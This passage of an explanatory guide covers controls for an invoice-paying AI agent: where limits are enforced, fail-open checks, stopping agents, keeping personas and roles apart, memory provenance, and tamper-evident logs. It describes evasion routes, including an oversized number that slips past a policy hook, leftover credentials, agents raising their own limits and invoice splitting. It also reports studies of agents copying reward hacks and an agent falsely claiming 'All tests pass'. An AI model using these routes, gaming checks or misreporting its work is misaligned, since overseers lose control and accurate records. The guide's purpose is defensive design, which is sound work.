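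The fourth step matters because a rule can be installed but never applied. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested his own control system, Oathpost, which can check calls in an agent's code, in a gateway in front of its tools, in a network proxy or in a hook. When a call reached Oathpost without a destination attached, it treated a rule restricting destinations as "not applicable" and allowed the call. A list of approved destinations would therefore have no effect at a gateway that never passes destinations to Oathpost.

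Toyoda and colleagues also start each measurement only after the control has rejected one forbidden action and logged the rejection, because a program can be running without yet enforcing anything. The company could run the same test each morning before it starts the agent.

### An oversized payment by three routes

Suppose this exercise finds two credentials on the invoice agent's machine. One is the agent's own. The other is left over from an old month-end script, opens the same account and has no limit of its own. The agent can also run commands. The table shows what happens if the model tries to send £50,000:

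| Layer | By the payment tool | By script, with the agent's credential | By script, with the second credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness: £2,000 ceiling on the tool | Stopped | Gets through | Gets through |
| Proxy: £2,000 ceiling on calls | Stopped | Gets through | Gets through |
| Sandbox: connections to the proxy only | Gets through | Stopped | Stopped |
| Payment service: £2,000 ceiling on the agent's credential | Stopped | Stopped | Gets through |
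| Payment service: £2,000 ceiling on the account | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The harness and the proxy fail in exactly the same places, so a company that has one gains little here by adding the other.

The sandbox does well against scripts because a script has to connect to something. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, makes this case for the network boundary in general, pointing out that most of the changes an agent can make require an outgoing request. But the sandbox row assumes that the payment tool runs on the far side of the proxy. If the tool runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox has to permit connections to the payment service, and then the script can use them too.

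Only the ceiling on the account stops all three attempts. It would also stop the finance manager from paying a £30,000 bill, which is another reason to give the agent its own account with a few days' money in it. The leftover credential may then still open the larger account, where the agent's ceiling doesn't apply, so the company should delete that credential.

### When the check itself fails

Sometimes a check can't give an answer because its server is down or it can't read the request. It fails closed if the action is then blocked, and fails open if the action goes ahead. Shaw found a case where this difference determined the outcome.

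Oathpost's hook, the part that checks a coding agent's calls, first measures the size of each request. The measuring code can't handle whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more. The hook treated the resulting error as a sign that the request was too large, and did not send it to the program that makes the decisions. When Shaw set the hook to fail closed, it refused the call but left no record of a decision. When he set it to fail open, it gave no verdict and added one to a counter of missing records, and the coding agent's own permission settings then determined whether the call ran.

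By default, the check failed open, even for agents whose policy was supposed to be enforced. A model, or an attacker steering it, could so escape the policy by including one very large number. With a hook like this, a supplier with 17-digit invoice numbers could trigger the same failure by accident if the harness sent them as numbers rather than text. Shaw's own test cases didn't include such a number, and he found the defect only by generating 1,360 more cases.

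A payment check should clearly fail closed, blocking all payments while it is down. A morning's outage would then delay some supplier payments until the afternoon, whereas failing open would let the agent make 20 unchecked payments an hour. The company could still let the agent read invoices and draft proposals during the outage, since neither moves any money.

A check can also work correctly and block nothing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates mediation, where software observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, where it blocks or changes the action. Many products have an observation mode so that a company can try out a policy without interrupting work. Oathpost also defaults to this mode for any role the policy doesn't recognise, including a known role with the wrong capitalisation. A typing error could therefore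 make Oathpost log every violation of an agent's rules without blocking any.

### Rules the agent can rewrite

If the £2,000 ceiling is set in a file that the agent can edit, the ceiling is advisory. An agent that reaches the limit while trying to finish its work might raise it without any attacker's help, just as it might change any other setting that was causing an error. The harness's own check is poor protection for the file, because file writes of the kind Toyoda and colleagues tested went round the harness's checks in every run.

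The rules and the code that applies them should therefore belong to a different user account, ideally on a different machine, and the agent's account should have at most read access. AEGIS, for example, is installed by adding two lines to the start-up script, so anything that can edit the script can remove them. A person should approve changes to the rules, and the check should record which version of the rules it used for each decision.

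### Stopping an agent partway through

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. According to The Next Web, he argued that an authorized person must always be able to stop a model mid-task.

Cancelling a task doesn't necessarily end the agent's authority to act. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who cancels a flight booking while an agent is making it. The agent's authority to pay should end at that moment, but they found no standard mechanism for ending it. Credentials usually expire at a set time, regardless of whether the task is still running. If the invoice agent's credential lasts an hour and the payment service doesn't check for cancellations, the agent could make 20 more payments after the finance manager presses stop. Those payments would total £4,000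 at the usual size, and could reach the £10,000 daily limit.

The order of the steps matters:

1. Make the payment service refuse the agent's credential.
2. Cancel the proposals and approvals waiting in the paying program.
3. Stop the harness, along with any sub-agents, background programs and scheduled jobs.
4. List the payments that have gone out and those the payment service has yet to confirm.

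Stopping the harness before revoking the agent's access may leave a script running with a working credential. Agentao can pass a cancellation on to its tools, but only to those whose developers built in support for it. The forwarder that Miller and colleagues described would be a good way to revoke access first, and would also cut off any sub-agents.

The finance manager should have this control herself, since the engineer who runs the harness may be asleep. The company should also try it in the middle of a batch on the test account and count the payments that go through afterwards.

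### One strong check or several weaker ones

Delay is rarely a reason to leave out a layer. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds for a check that only applies rules on the local machine. Shaw measured medians from 39.5 milliseconds for a check in the agent's code to 91.8 milliseconds for one in a gateway, including the time to write the log. At 91.8 milliseconds each, checking 40 payments a day takes under four seconds. Checks that consult a model are slower. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the rule-based layers together took 0.0113 milliseconds and the model-based layer took 358 milliseconds, so a coding agent that made 10,000 calls would spend about an hour waiting for the model-based layer.

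Enforcing a limit in several places takes more upkeep. If a £2,000 ceiling is set in four places and the company lowers it to £1,500 in only three, a script that goes through the fourth may still be held only to the old limit. Having every layer use the same decision program avoids this. Oathpost works that way, and its other three enforcement points matched the check in the agent's code in all 1,865 comparisons.

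But then the layers share whatever is wrong with the decision program. The chance that two checks both miss a bad payment is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

If two checks each miss one bad payment in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same bad payment only one time in 10,000. But if both consult a supplier table that contains a fraudster's account, the second check will miss any payment to that account that the first misses, so it adds no protection.

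Oathpost tries to reduce this risk by running every request through two separately written policy engines and refusing to decide if they disagree. Shaw planted 350 small faults in the engines and the code they share. Of the 343 that loaded, 228 made the engines disagree, so two engines are better than one, but they are much less independent than they look. Five faults in the shared code made both engines wrong in the same way, and were exposed only by correct answers that a person had written in advance. Another 86 faults got past every test, although some of those changes were harmless.

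For the invoice agent, the strong check at the payment service should come first. It needs the supplier table, the £2,000 ceiling and the £10,000 total, and it applies to every route to the account. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) suggests reserving such checks for rules that meet four conditions: software can observe the event beforehand, the rule is definite enough to decide, people can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. A payment ceiling meets all four. "Query anything that looks odd" is not definite enough, so it belongs in the harness, where the model can read the email.

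The harness is also the place to compare each payment with its invoice, and the sandbox is worth having in case somebody leaves another credential where the agent could find it. A proxy that enforces the same ceiling again can be added later. If the payment service doesn't offer such limits, the paying program can apply them, provided it runs on a machine the agent can't control and holds the only credential for the account.

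## Keeping an agent's personas and roles apart

A ceiling on the account limits how much money the invoice agent can lose, but the same agent still reads strangers' emails, answers them in the company's voice and proposes the payments. It does all this under one persona, meaning the instructions, tone and role that define how it presents itself and works. Suppose the purchasing manager, tired of complaints, rewrites the persona to be warmer and to "do everything possible to get suppliers paid quickly". He only meant to change how the agent writes, but the new instructions may also make the model more likely to accept a doubtful invoice.

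Changing an agent's persona should not change what the agent is authorised to do. Also, two agents, or two roles that run on the same model, should not share credentials, memory or a name in the log. A company can easily achieve one of these aims without the other. For example, if the payment service enforces an agent's limits, changing the agent's tone gives it no new rights, but the agent may still share a login with five others.

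### Editing a persona without changing its powers

A model receives its tone and its procedures as the same kind of text, so it is hard to check what an edit changes. Xi gives the example of telling a coding agent to "refactor more aggressively". This could change only the agent's style, or it could change what the agent does to the files, and software that sees only the edited prompt can't reliably distinguish the two. A company can re-check all the agent's work after every edit, which soon discourages people from improving the persona, or it can let edits through without re-checking and lose a reliable record of the work.

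Xi's design, Persona–Execution Separation, puts the persona and the work in different trust domains. A trust domain is a part of a system run under one set of permissions and one standard of logging. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

1. The persona lives only in a permissive domain, where staff can edit it without approval. It talks to suppliers and can ask for work to start.
2. The work runs in a restrictive domain with no persona, only a fixed procedure, approvals and an audit log. Xi's platform rejected even a read-only copy of the persona there, because somebody would have to keep the two copies in step.
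3. The persona has a list of the procedures it may start, and it starts one by sending a work order in a fixed format. It can't change the procedure.
4. A bridge between the domains lets progress reports out and keeps the underlying data in. It refuses anything that its rules don't expressly allow. (The pilot added one exception, for documents in which software has masked the sensitive parts.)
5. The agent has one identity across both domains. Its name, role and list of procedures change only with approval, and the audit log refers to these, so the tone can change daily without breaking the record.

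*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness built at Amazon, is stricter about who may write a persona. A persona in L3M is three text files that any number of agents can use. Each agent can edit its own copy, but only a human's command can publish a change to the version that new agents start from. Persona text goes at the top of the system prompt, which makes it the highest-privilege text an agent reads. If agents could publish changes, an agent misled by a web page could pass its new instructions to all the others. L3M stores permissions separately, in a record that the agent never writes, and each agent has its own permissions and log even when it shares a persona. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives each agent a persona file and puts the permission checks in the software that runs the agents.

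Xi can allow free editing of the persona because the persona can't change the procedure. But the persona still influences which work orders the agent sends, so the purchasing manager's edit could produce more doubtful invoices without giving the agent any new rights. The company could reasonably let him edit the persona without approval, forbid the agent from editing it, and record which version was in use for each payment. Xi leaves recording the version to future work.

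### The pilot

Xi's design came out of five decisions made between 19 July and 17 August 2026 on a platform of "digital employees" for financial firms. To test it, Xi changed a persona five times, with edits ranging from a small adjustment of tone to an instruction to skip approvals and rewrite the audit log. No change led to a new approval, another compliance review or an invalidated record, and the result was the same on five models. Xi acknowledges that this only confirms the design, because persona edits never cross the bridge and any other result would have meant a bug.

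In another test, which could have failed, the agent prepared the same investment memo before and after a change of persona. Four of the five models passed, as the approvals and the kinds of tool used stayed the same. The wording differed, but it also differed between two runs with the same persona. The fifth model, qwen3.8-max, never finished the memo.

Xi repeated the experiment with coding agents, using five models from four providers for five rounds each. A persona with a different coding style changed the code but did not change the sequence of steps in any of the 25 rounds. When Xi connected the persona to the procedure and added "skip the test step" to its text, the sequence changed in all 25. The second result is more informative because it shows that the models would have followed the persona if its text had reached the procedure. On the financial platform, the bridge's checks took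 69.4 milliseconds per round in one mode and 41.0 in another, or 0.11% and 0.08% of the total time, not counting the wait for a person's approval.

Xi also recovered a version of the platform from before the separation and found that persona edits didn't affect its procedures either, but only because the programmers had happened never to connect the persona to that part of the system. When Xi connected it, the output changed in every round, though the tools and approvals did not. Many companies' agents may have the same accidental separation. They would pass an inspection today, but an engineer could undo the separation without noticing by adding one line to the code that builds the prompt.

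The pilot can't show that two domains work better than one, because Xi had no measurements from a single-domain system to compare it with. It covered one platform, run by its own developers without production traffic, and Xi doesn't present the pilot as a security analysis. A small set of attacks exposed a bug that let the platform accept the same approval twice if both submissions arrived together. This bug would matter for payments, and Xi reports a fix.

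### Isolating roles that share a model

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) studied assistants that run several apps, whose instructions and data usually share one prompt. They described two failures that needed no attacker. In the first, they installed a fiction-writing app, which told the model to treat every request as the start of a story, beside an app for diagnosing symptoms. A user who reported fatigue and persistent pain got a mixture of fantasy and medical advice. In the second, the assistant gave a travel app details of heart surgery that the user had shared with a medical app.

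IsolateGPT gives each app its own model instance and memory. A central hub connects the apps, using ordinary code to pass messages in a fixed format. The user must give permission before one app's data reaches another.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which an app tried to control another app or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, and every request carried a warning. They didn't test how users would respond, and studies of approval prompts give little reason for confidence in users' judgment. Xi's bridge applies fixed rules to most messages, which suits an invoice desk better because the same few kinds of message cross the bridge 40 times a day.

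IsolateGPT makes it harder for an attack to spread from one app to another, such as from an app that reads email to one that makes payments. It isn't designed to stop attacks inside a single app, so a hostile email can still take over the app that reads it.

### Claims that lose their source in memory

Separate credentials help less if one role's memory feeds another's. An agent that works for weeks usually uses a model to condense its conversations into short notes. "An email claims that the supplier's new account is 40718823" can become "The supplier's account is 40718823", which reads like something the company has checked.

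Zhan, Guo and colleagues tested this in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) with 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came once from the user and once from a source that couldn't authorise the action, such as an outside report. They combined seven ways of writing notes with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims gained authority they shouldn't have had. The other combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, 8.2% kept their source's limits, and the notes left out the rest.

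Losing a note's source matters when an agent acts on the note. Given a note with no source, models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases, about as often as when the user had authorised it (49.4%). Naming the source in the note's text reduced the rate only to 40.5%. A separate label for the claim's authority worked far better. In full runs from conversation to action, automatically assigned labels cut unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 to none, and completed tasks went from 139 to 140.

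Labels can still fail if only the model reads them. GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when notes had correct labels but had lost their sources. The program that decides on payments should therefore check the labels directly. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) limits a claim's authority according to its source. A claim in an outside document counts only as a description, even if the model that extracts it marks it as a permission.

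An agent can also mistake its own records for permission. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fed lines from an agent's action log back into its history. The model that wrote the agent's memory created 171 permission records based only on those lines, compared with 4 in the control. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 points lower than in the control. The invoice agent therefore shouldn't build its memory from its own log.

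### When the persona drops out

In February 2026 an always-on assistant named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the problem to the harness, which kept the conversation in the prompt but sent the persona only at the start of a session. In tests, 37 of 40 sessions run this way went wrong, compared with none of the 20 in which the harness sent the persona on every turn. Resending the persona fixed the problem in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

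Agents that run on timers may be especially prone to mistaking their own persona for someone else. When the harness dropped the Paul persona just after an exchange with a person that was rich in that persona, the agent treated Paul as somebody else in none of 20 sessions. When the harness dropped it just after a single automatic check-in, the agent made that mistake in eight of ten sessions, and all ten went wrong in some way.

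The failure often didn't show in the transcript. Eighteen agents seemed to recover after the user contradicted them, but when Fraile Navarro asked who was speaking, only one of them still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents in the control group. These tests used one model and closely related harnesses, so other agents may behave differently.

If the company had written "never discuss one supplier's invoices with another" only in the persona, a fault like this could remove the rule while the agent's login still worked. Permissions therefore have to hold even if the persona is changed or lost. The harness should check on each turn that the persona is in the prompt, and the log should take the agent's name from its credential, whatever the agent calls itself.

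### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents with separate credentials can still copy bad behaviour from one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade them to write code aimed at the test. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

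Those networks didn't mark any work as accepted. In smaller teams whose shared record marked accepted work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) still cheated.

Handing the work to a new agent helped more. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

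Vaid tested only programming tasks, usually planted the first cheat, and ran most of the experiments on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Whether agents cheat also depends on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem Vaid gave the networks.

Suppose the company runs four payment agents that share a record of completed invoices. One of them splits an invoice for £1,800 into two payments of £900, which avoids the approval rule at £1,000, and the record marks both as paid. The other three may well conclude that this method works. The deciding program should add up the payments for each invoice, which would stop this. Each agent should also see only the entries it needs for its own invoices, to slow the spread of other ways around the rules.

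### Splitting the invoice agent

The company can split its agent into a supplier desk, which has the persona, and a payment role, which has none:

| | Supplier desk | Payment role |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Persona that the purchasing manager can edit | Fixed procedure that changes only with approval |
| Reads | Supplier mailbox | Invoice forms, purchase orders, supplier table |
| Can do | Answer suppliers, send receipts, submit invoice forms | Propose payments, add ledger lines |
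| Login | Mailbox | Paying program and ledger |
| Memory | Notes on correspondence, labelled by source | Payments and approvals |
| Name in the log | supplier-desk | payments |

The paying program still holds the only bank credential. The desk shouldn't start the payment role as its sub-agent, because the desk has no right to propose payments and so can't pass that right on. The company should give the desk and the payment role their permissions directly.

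For each invoice, the desk submits a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number, the amount and a reference to the original email. The form has no space for free text because free text could contain an instruction. The payment role returns a date and one of four statuses (received, held, approved or paid). It doesn't return bank details or the reason for a hold, because a fraudster could use the reason to learn which check the invoice had failed. The software that delivers the form adds the sender's name, as L3M's does with messages between agents, so the desk can't submit anything in the finance manager's name.

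If an attacker takes over the desk through a hostile email, they can write to suppliers and submit false forms, but can't propose a payment. However, if the desk enters £910 for a £91 invoice, the payment role will propose £910 unless it has a purchase order to check the amount against.

Now suppose the company saves time by giving both a single login called "invoices", with all the permissions in the table. The log shows that "invoices" proposed a payment of £910 at 14:32. The payment role may have worked from a bad form, or the desk may have followed a hostile email and called the paying program itself. In the first case somebody needs to correct a form, and in the second they need to shut down the desk and check everything it has sent. They can't tell which happened from the log, and the name of the model wouldn't help because both use the same one. Anyone tracing responsibility back to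 a person could start from the wrong agent.

With separate logins, the payment program would have refused the desk's request and recorded the attempt under the desk's name. The finance manager could also block a compromised desk without stopping payments.

### What the split costs

Xi recommends two domains only when several people share an agent, someone has to audit its work, and its persona is likely to keep changing. Otherwise, one domain takes fewer resources. The invoice agent would be worth splitting into two domains even if its persona never changed, because it reads emails from strangers and proposes payments.

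The extra time is tolerable. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time of about three-quarters of Wu and colleagues' queries, but queries that used several apps took 65.3 seconds on average instead of 30.3. At 40 invoices a day, an extra 35 seconds each adds up to about 23 minutes. In a sample of the queries, model costs were 1.85 times as high with isolation. Staff also have to maintain two sets of permissions and may have to re-enter information that the other role already has.

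Losing context is a more serious drawback of splitting the roles. For example, an approved supplier's invoice might arrive with a covering email saying that the firm stopped trading last week. A single agent that read the email might have queried the invoice. After the split, the desk reads the email, but the payment role sees only a valid form for an ordinary amount, so it proposes the payment.

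It can recover some of this by adding one field to the form, "Is anything odd?", answered yes, no or unclear. Eisenach and colleagues describe a similar arrangement where an agent with no permissions reads an untrusted page and returns one of three such words to the agent that acts. For invoices, "yes" or "unclear" should hold the payment until a person has read the email, and "no" should leave every other check in place. An attacker who controls the desk could then use the field to delay payments but not to release them.

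## Keeping a log that can settle what happened

Suppose the stationery firm's bookkeeper calls in March about a £910 payment the firm received in January for a £91 invoice. The finance manager wants to know whether the supplier desk copied the amount wrongly or the payment role misread the form, and whether either broke a rule. She can see from the separate logins which role proposed the payment. She can learn the rest only if the log recorded it in January and nobody has changed that record since.

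### Five conditions

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a verdict and defend it. The last column of this table gives a log for the invoice agent that fails each one:

| Condition | The auditor's question | A log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | "Payment tool called", with no amount or account |
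| Coverage of the whole run | In what circumstances? | The payment, without the two refused attempts before it |
| Decidable policies | Did it break a rule? | A payment of £1,450, with no field for approval |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | One login that two roles share |
| Trustworthy evidence | Can anyone rely on the record? | A file that any administrator can edit |

A log can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Nian and colleagues measure the first condition with two figures, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields recorded for each. A log that records only "payment tool called" for each payment would score 100% on the first figure and close to zero on the second. Coverage also needs two figures, because a log that includes nine of a run's ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand.

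Gaps in the log can make a bad run look like a good one. If the agent in the payment role is refused a £1,800 payment and then splits the invoice to avoid the approval rule, a log without refusals shows only two ordinary payments of £900.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

To check a payment against the £1,000 approval rule, an auditor needs the amount, the time of the payment, and a record of who approved it and when. Suppose the log records everything except approvals. It shows that at 11:02 the payment role paid £1,450 to supplier 118 for invoice 4471. The manager may have approved this, or the check may have failed and let it through. The auditor can't tell whether the payment complied, so the rule is undecidable for this payment.

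Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields a rule needs, and let R be all the fields the log has kept about the steps that bear on the rule, including any approval steps. The rule is decidable only if R contains every field in F (F ⊆ R).

They say themselves that this isn't a deep result, and the proof does little more than apply the definition. But it has a practical consequence that is easy to overlook, which is that logging more events doesn't help. At three large payments a day, the company would have 1,095 payments by the end of the year that nobody could check against the approval rule, however many other entries it had kept. (The amount alone settles the matter for a £200 payment, so the missing field only affects the payments for which the company wrote the rule.)

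An empty field is almost as bad as a missing one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a missing value may mean that the event never occurred, that the recorder left it out, or that an older format stored it somewhere else. The deciding program should therefore write "not required" or "none found" in the approval field instead of leaving it blank.

### A monitor without approvals or timestamps

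In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tried to check rules of this kind by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, a program that tests a log against rules about order and time. Each of their five general rules allowed an agent to take a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money, only if an approval came earlier in the log.

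In AgentDojo's runs with GPT-4o, the monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The logs contained no approvals, so "pay only with approval" had the same effect as "never pay", and in the banking tasks the monitor flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The logs also had no timestamps, so the age of an approval couldn't be tested. An auditor with such a log couldn't check whether the invoice agent had used an approval after its four hours were up.

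A company has to build an approval step before it can log approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later turn in which to approve anything, so an extra column for approvals in the log would have stayed empty. In τ-bench, another benchmark, the user talks with the agent throughout, and 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent makes a change.

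Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms by having the monitor flag a transfer only if its recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. The share of harmless banking runs flagged by the payment rule fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, though there were only 25 such runs, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But when they planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker's account as known in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by counting an account as known only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. The weak and repaired rules performed identically on logs without planted lines, so a company that tests its monitor only on such logs won't find this flaw.

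### What to record for each action

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log with eight fields for each event: the action the model proposed, the policy check, the human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the sources the agent used, the versions of the software, and any agent that delegated the work. Here is a similar entry for the stationery payment:

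| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of the event, and time the log received it | 14:32:07 and 14:32:08 |
| Run, role and versions | Run 3310, payments, procedure 12, with the model and harness versions |
| Requested action, with all its arguments | Pay invoice 882, supplier 64, £910.00 |
| Sources | Form 5127 from supplier-desk, with fingerprints of the form and the email |
| Authority used | The payments login, and its right to propose payments |
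| Decision, with the rules applied | Allowed under policy version 9: approved account, below £2,000, 24-hour total £7,422.40 |
| Approval | Not required |
| What the paying program sent, and the reply | £910.00 to the account on file; confirmed, with the bank's reference |
| Attempt | First |

This entry lets the manager answer the bookkeeper in a few minutes. The form lists £910, but the invoice attached to the email is for £91, so the desk copied the amount wrongly. The payment role followed its procedure, and no rule required anyone to approve the payment.

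Each log entry needs both the time the event happened and the time the log received the entry, because entries can arrive late or out of order, as *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns. Even accurate times don't prove that one event caused another when several programs are working at once, so each entry should also name the request that led to it.

For a retry, the last row should record which attempt it repeats and why the software allowed another. A refusal needs the same full entry as a payment, including the authority the agent tried to use. Developers can easily lose these entries. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) came with a logger for Claude Code that ran after each successful tool call. Claude Code reports failed calls through a separate event, so the logger never recorded a failed command until its developers registered it for both events.

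Separate fields also make the log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log, then searched for the policy check that had handled it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one.

### A hash chain on three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. A hash function turns an entry of any length into a short fingerprint. In a chain, software calculates each fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

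hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Real logs generally use SHA-256, which produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, but a toy version can show the idea. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the payment in pence, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Starting from zero, three payments by the invoice agent give:

| Entry | Payment | Calculation before dividing | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £212.40 | 31 × 0 + 21,240 | 303 |
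| 2 | £910.00 | 31 × 303 + 91,000 | 693 |
| 3 | £640.00 | 31 × 693 + 64,000 | 738 |

Suppose somebody changes the second payment to £91.00 to hide the mistake. The fingerprint for that entry should now be 547, but the log shows 693. If he changes the fingerprint to 547, the third one should be 200, but the log shows 738. So he has to recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end. After that, a check finds nothing wrong unless somebody else had noted the 738 where he couldn't alter it.

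(The toy function is also easy to cheat. Changing the second payment to £900.03 takes off exactly 997 pence, so the fingerprint stays at 693. SHA-256 is designed to make such a substitute infeasible to find.)

### Signatures and outside anchoring

A digital signature makes the recalculation harder. The logging program signs each entry, or each batch of entries, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the file but lacks the private key can't sign the altered entries. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest of their four levels of integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected logs. AEGIS, the tool-call firewall, signs and chains its records.

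But the company holds the key, so in a dispute with the stationery firm over what its agent did, it could rewrite the log and sign the new version. A signature also doesn't show whether an entry was changed before it was signed, so signing January's log in March would prove very little about what happened in January.

Outside anchoring deals with this by giving the latest fingerprint to someone the company doesn't control. The company could simply email 738 to an outside auditor every evening, or it could use a timestamping authority, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a version that uses a blockchain, but they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. If two firms have agreed on an auditor in advance, a timestamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is worth the trouble mainly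 when the parties to a dispute have never agreed on anyone neutral.

Anchoring protects only the log entries written before the last anchor. If the company anchors every evening, an intruder who takes over the logging machine in the afternoon can rewrite everything logged since the previous evening.

### Testing the log against tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. This was the share of changes that each design detected:

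| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | Sealed batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

None of the designs raised a false alarm. The 90% overstates how well the simple chain works, though, because it missed changes to the last entry every time. No later entry depends on that entry's fingerprint, and an intruder who has just made a payment would want to alter the last entry. Sealing fixes this by calculating one fingerprint over each batch of 100 events. The batch structure (a Merkle tree) also lets an auditor confirm that a single entry belongs to a batch without seeing the others.

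Someone who keeps two versions of a log can show one to the bank and the other to the auditor. Each version is internally consistent, so only a fingerprint published outside the company exposes the false one. Most of these results follow from the mathematics. They are good evidence that the code works, but weak evidence of how often a company would catch a real intruder.

Recording an event with the full design took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Preparing an anchor took about 30 milliseconds and was done once every 100 events. At that rate, anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

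### Missing actions and false entries

A chain preserves whatever the logging program wrote, even if it is wrong or incomplete. If the harness makes a payment and never logs it, or pays £910 and logs £91, every fingerprint will still match.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with aider, a harness for coding agents. They gave aider a hash chain and made it falsify its records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model did not write. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

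Harnesses also omit events from their records without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing calls the model had made, although each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also had a language model audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A second model agreed on 15 and gave the other partial credit.

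Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. A human panel noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

A separate program that runs outside the harness and keeps its own ledger worked much better. It records messages to and from the model, processes started and files changed. Events missing from the harness's record but present in the ledger are omissions, and events found only in the harness's record may be inventions. With all the rules fixed before the runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The ledger has to cover the agent's actions as well as its conversation. In another test, the harness reported to the model that a failed test had passed, so the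 false result also appeared in the ledger's messages, and only its record of processes exposed the change.

The invoice company already has a second record of every payment, kept by its bank. Each evening, software can compare the log with the bank statement to find payments that were never logged and logged payments that never happened. If the log records £91 and the statement shows £910, the company finds out that evening instead of in March. The bank statement doesn't show refusals or approvals, so the deciding program and the approval screen should each keep a record of them that the harness can't write to.

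### The model's own account

Like the PocketOS "confession", an agent's account of its work is something the model writes afterwards, and such accounts often differ from the record.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their tool calls in 5,115 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A short report has to leave most actions out, but when an agent had departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the work. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test.

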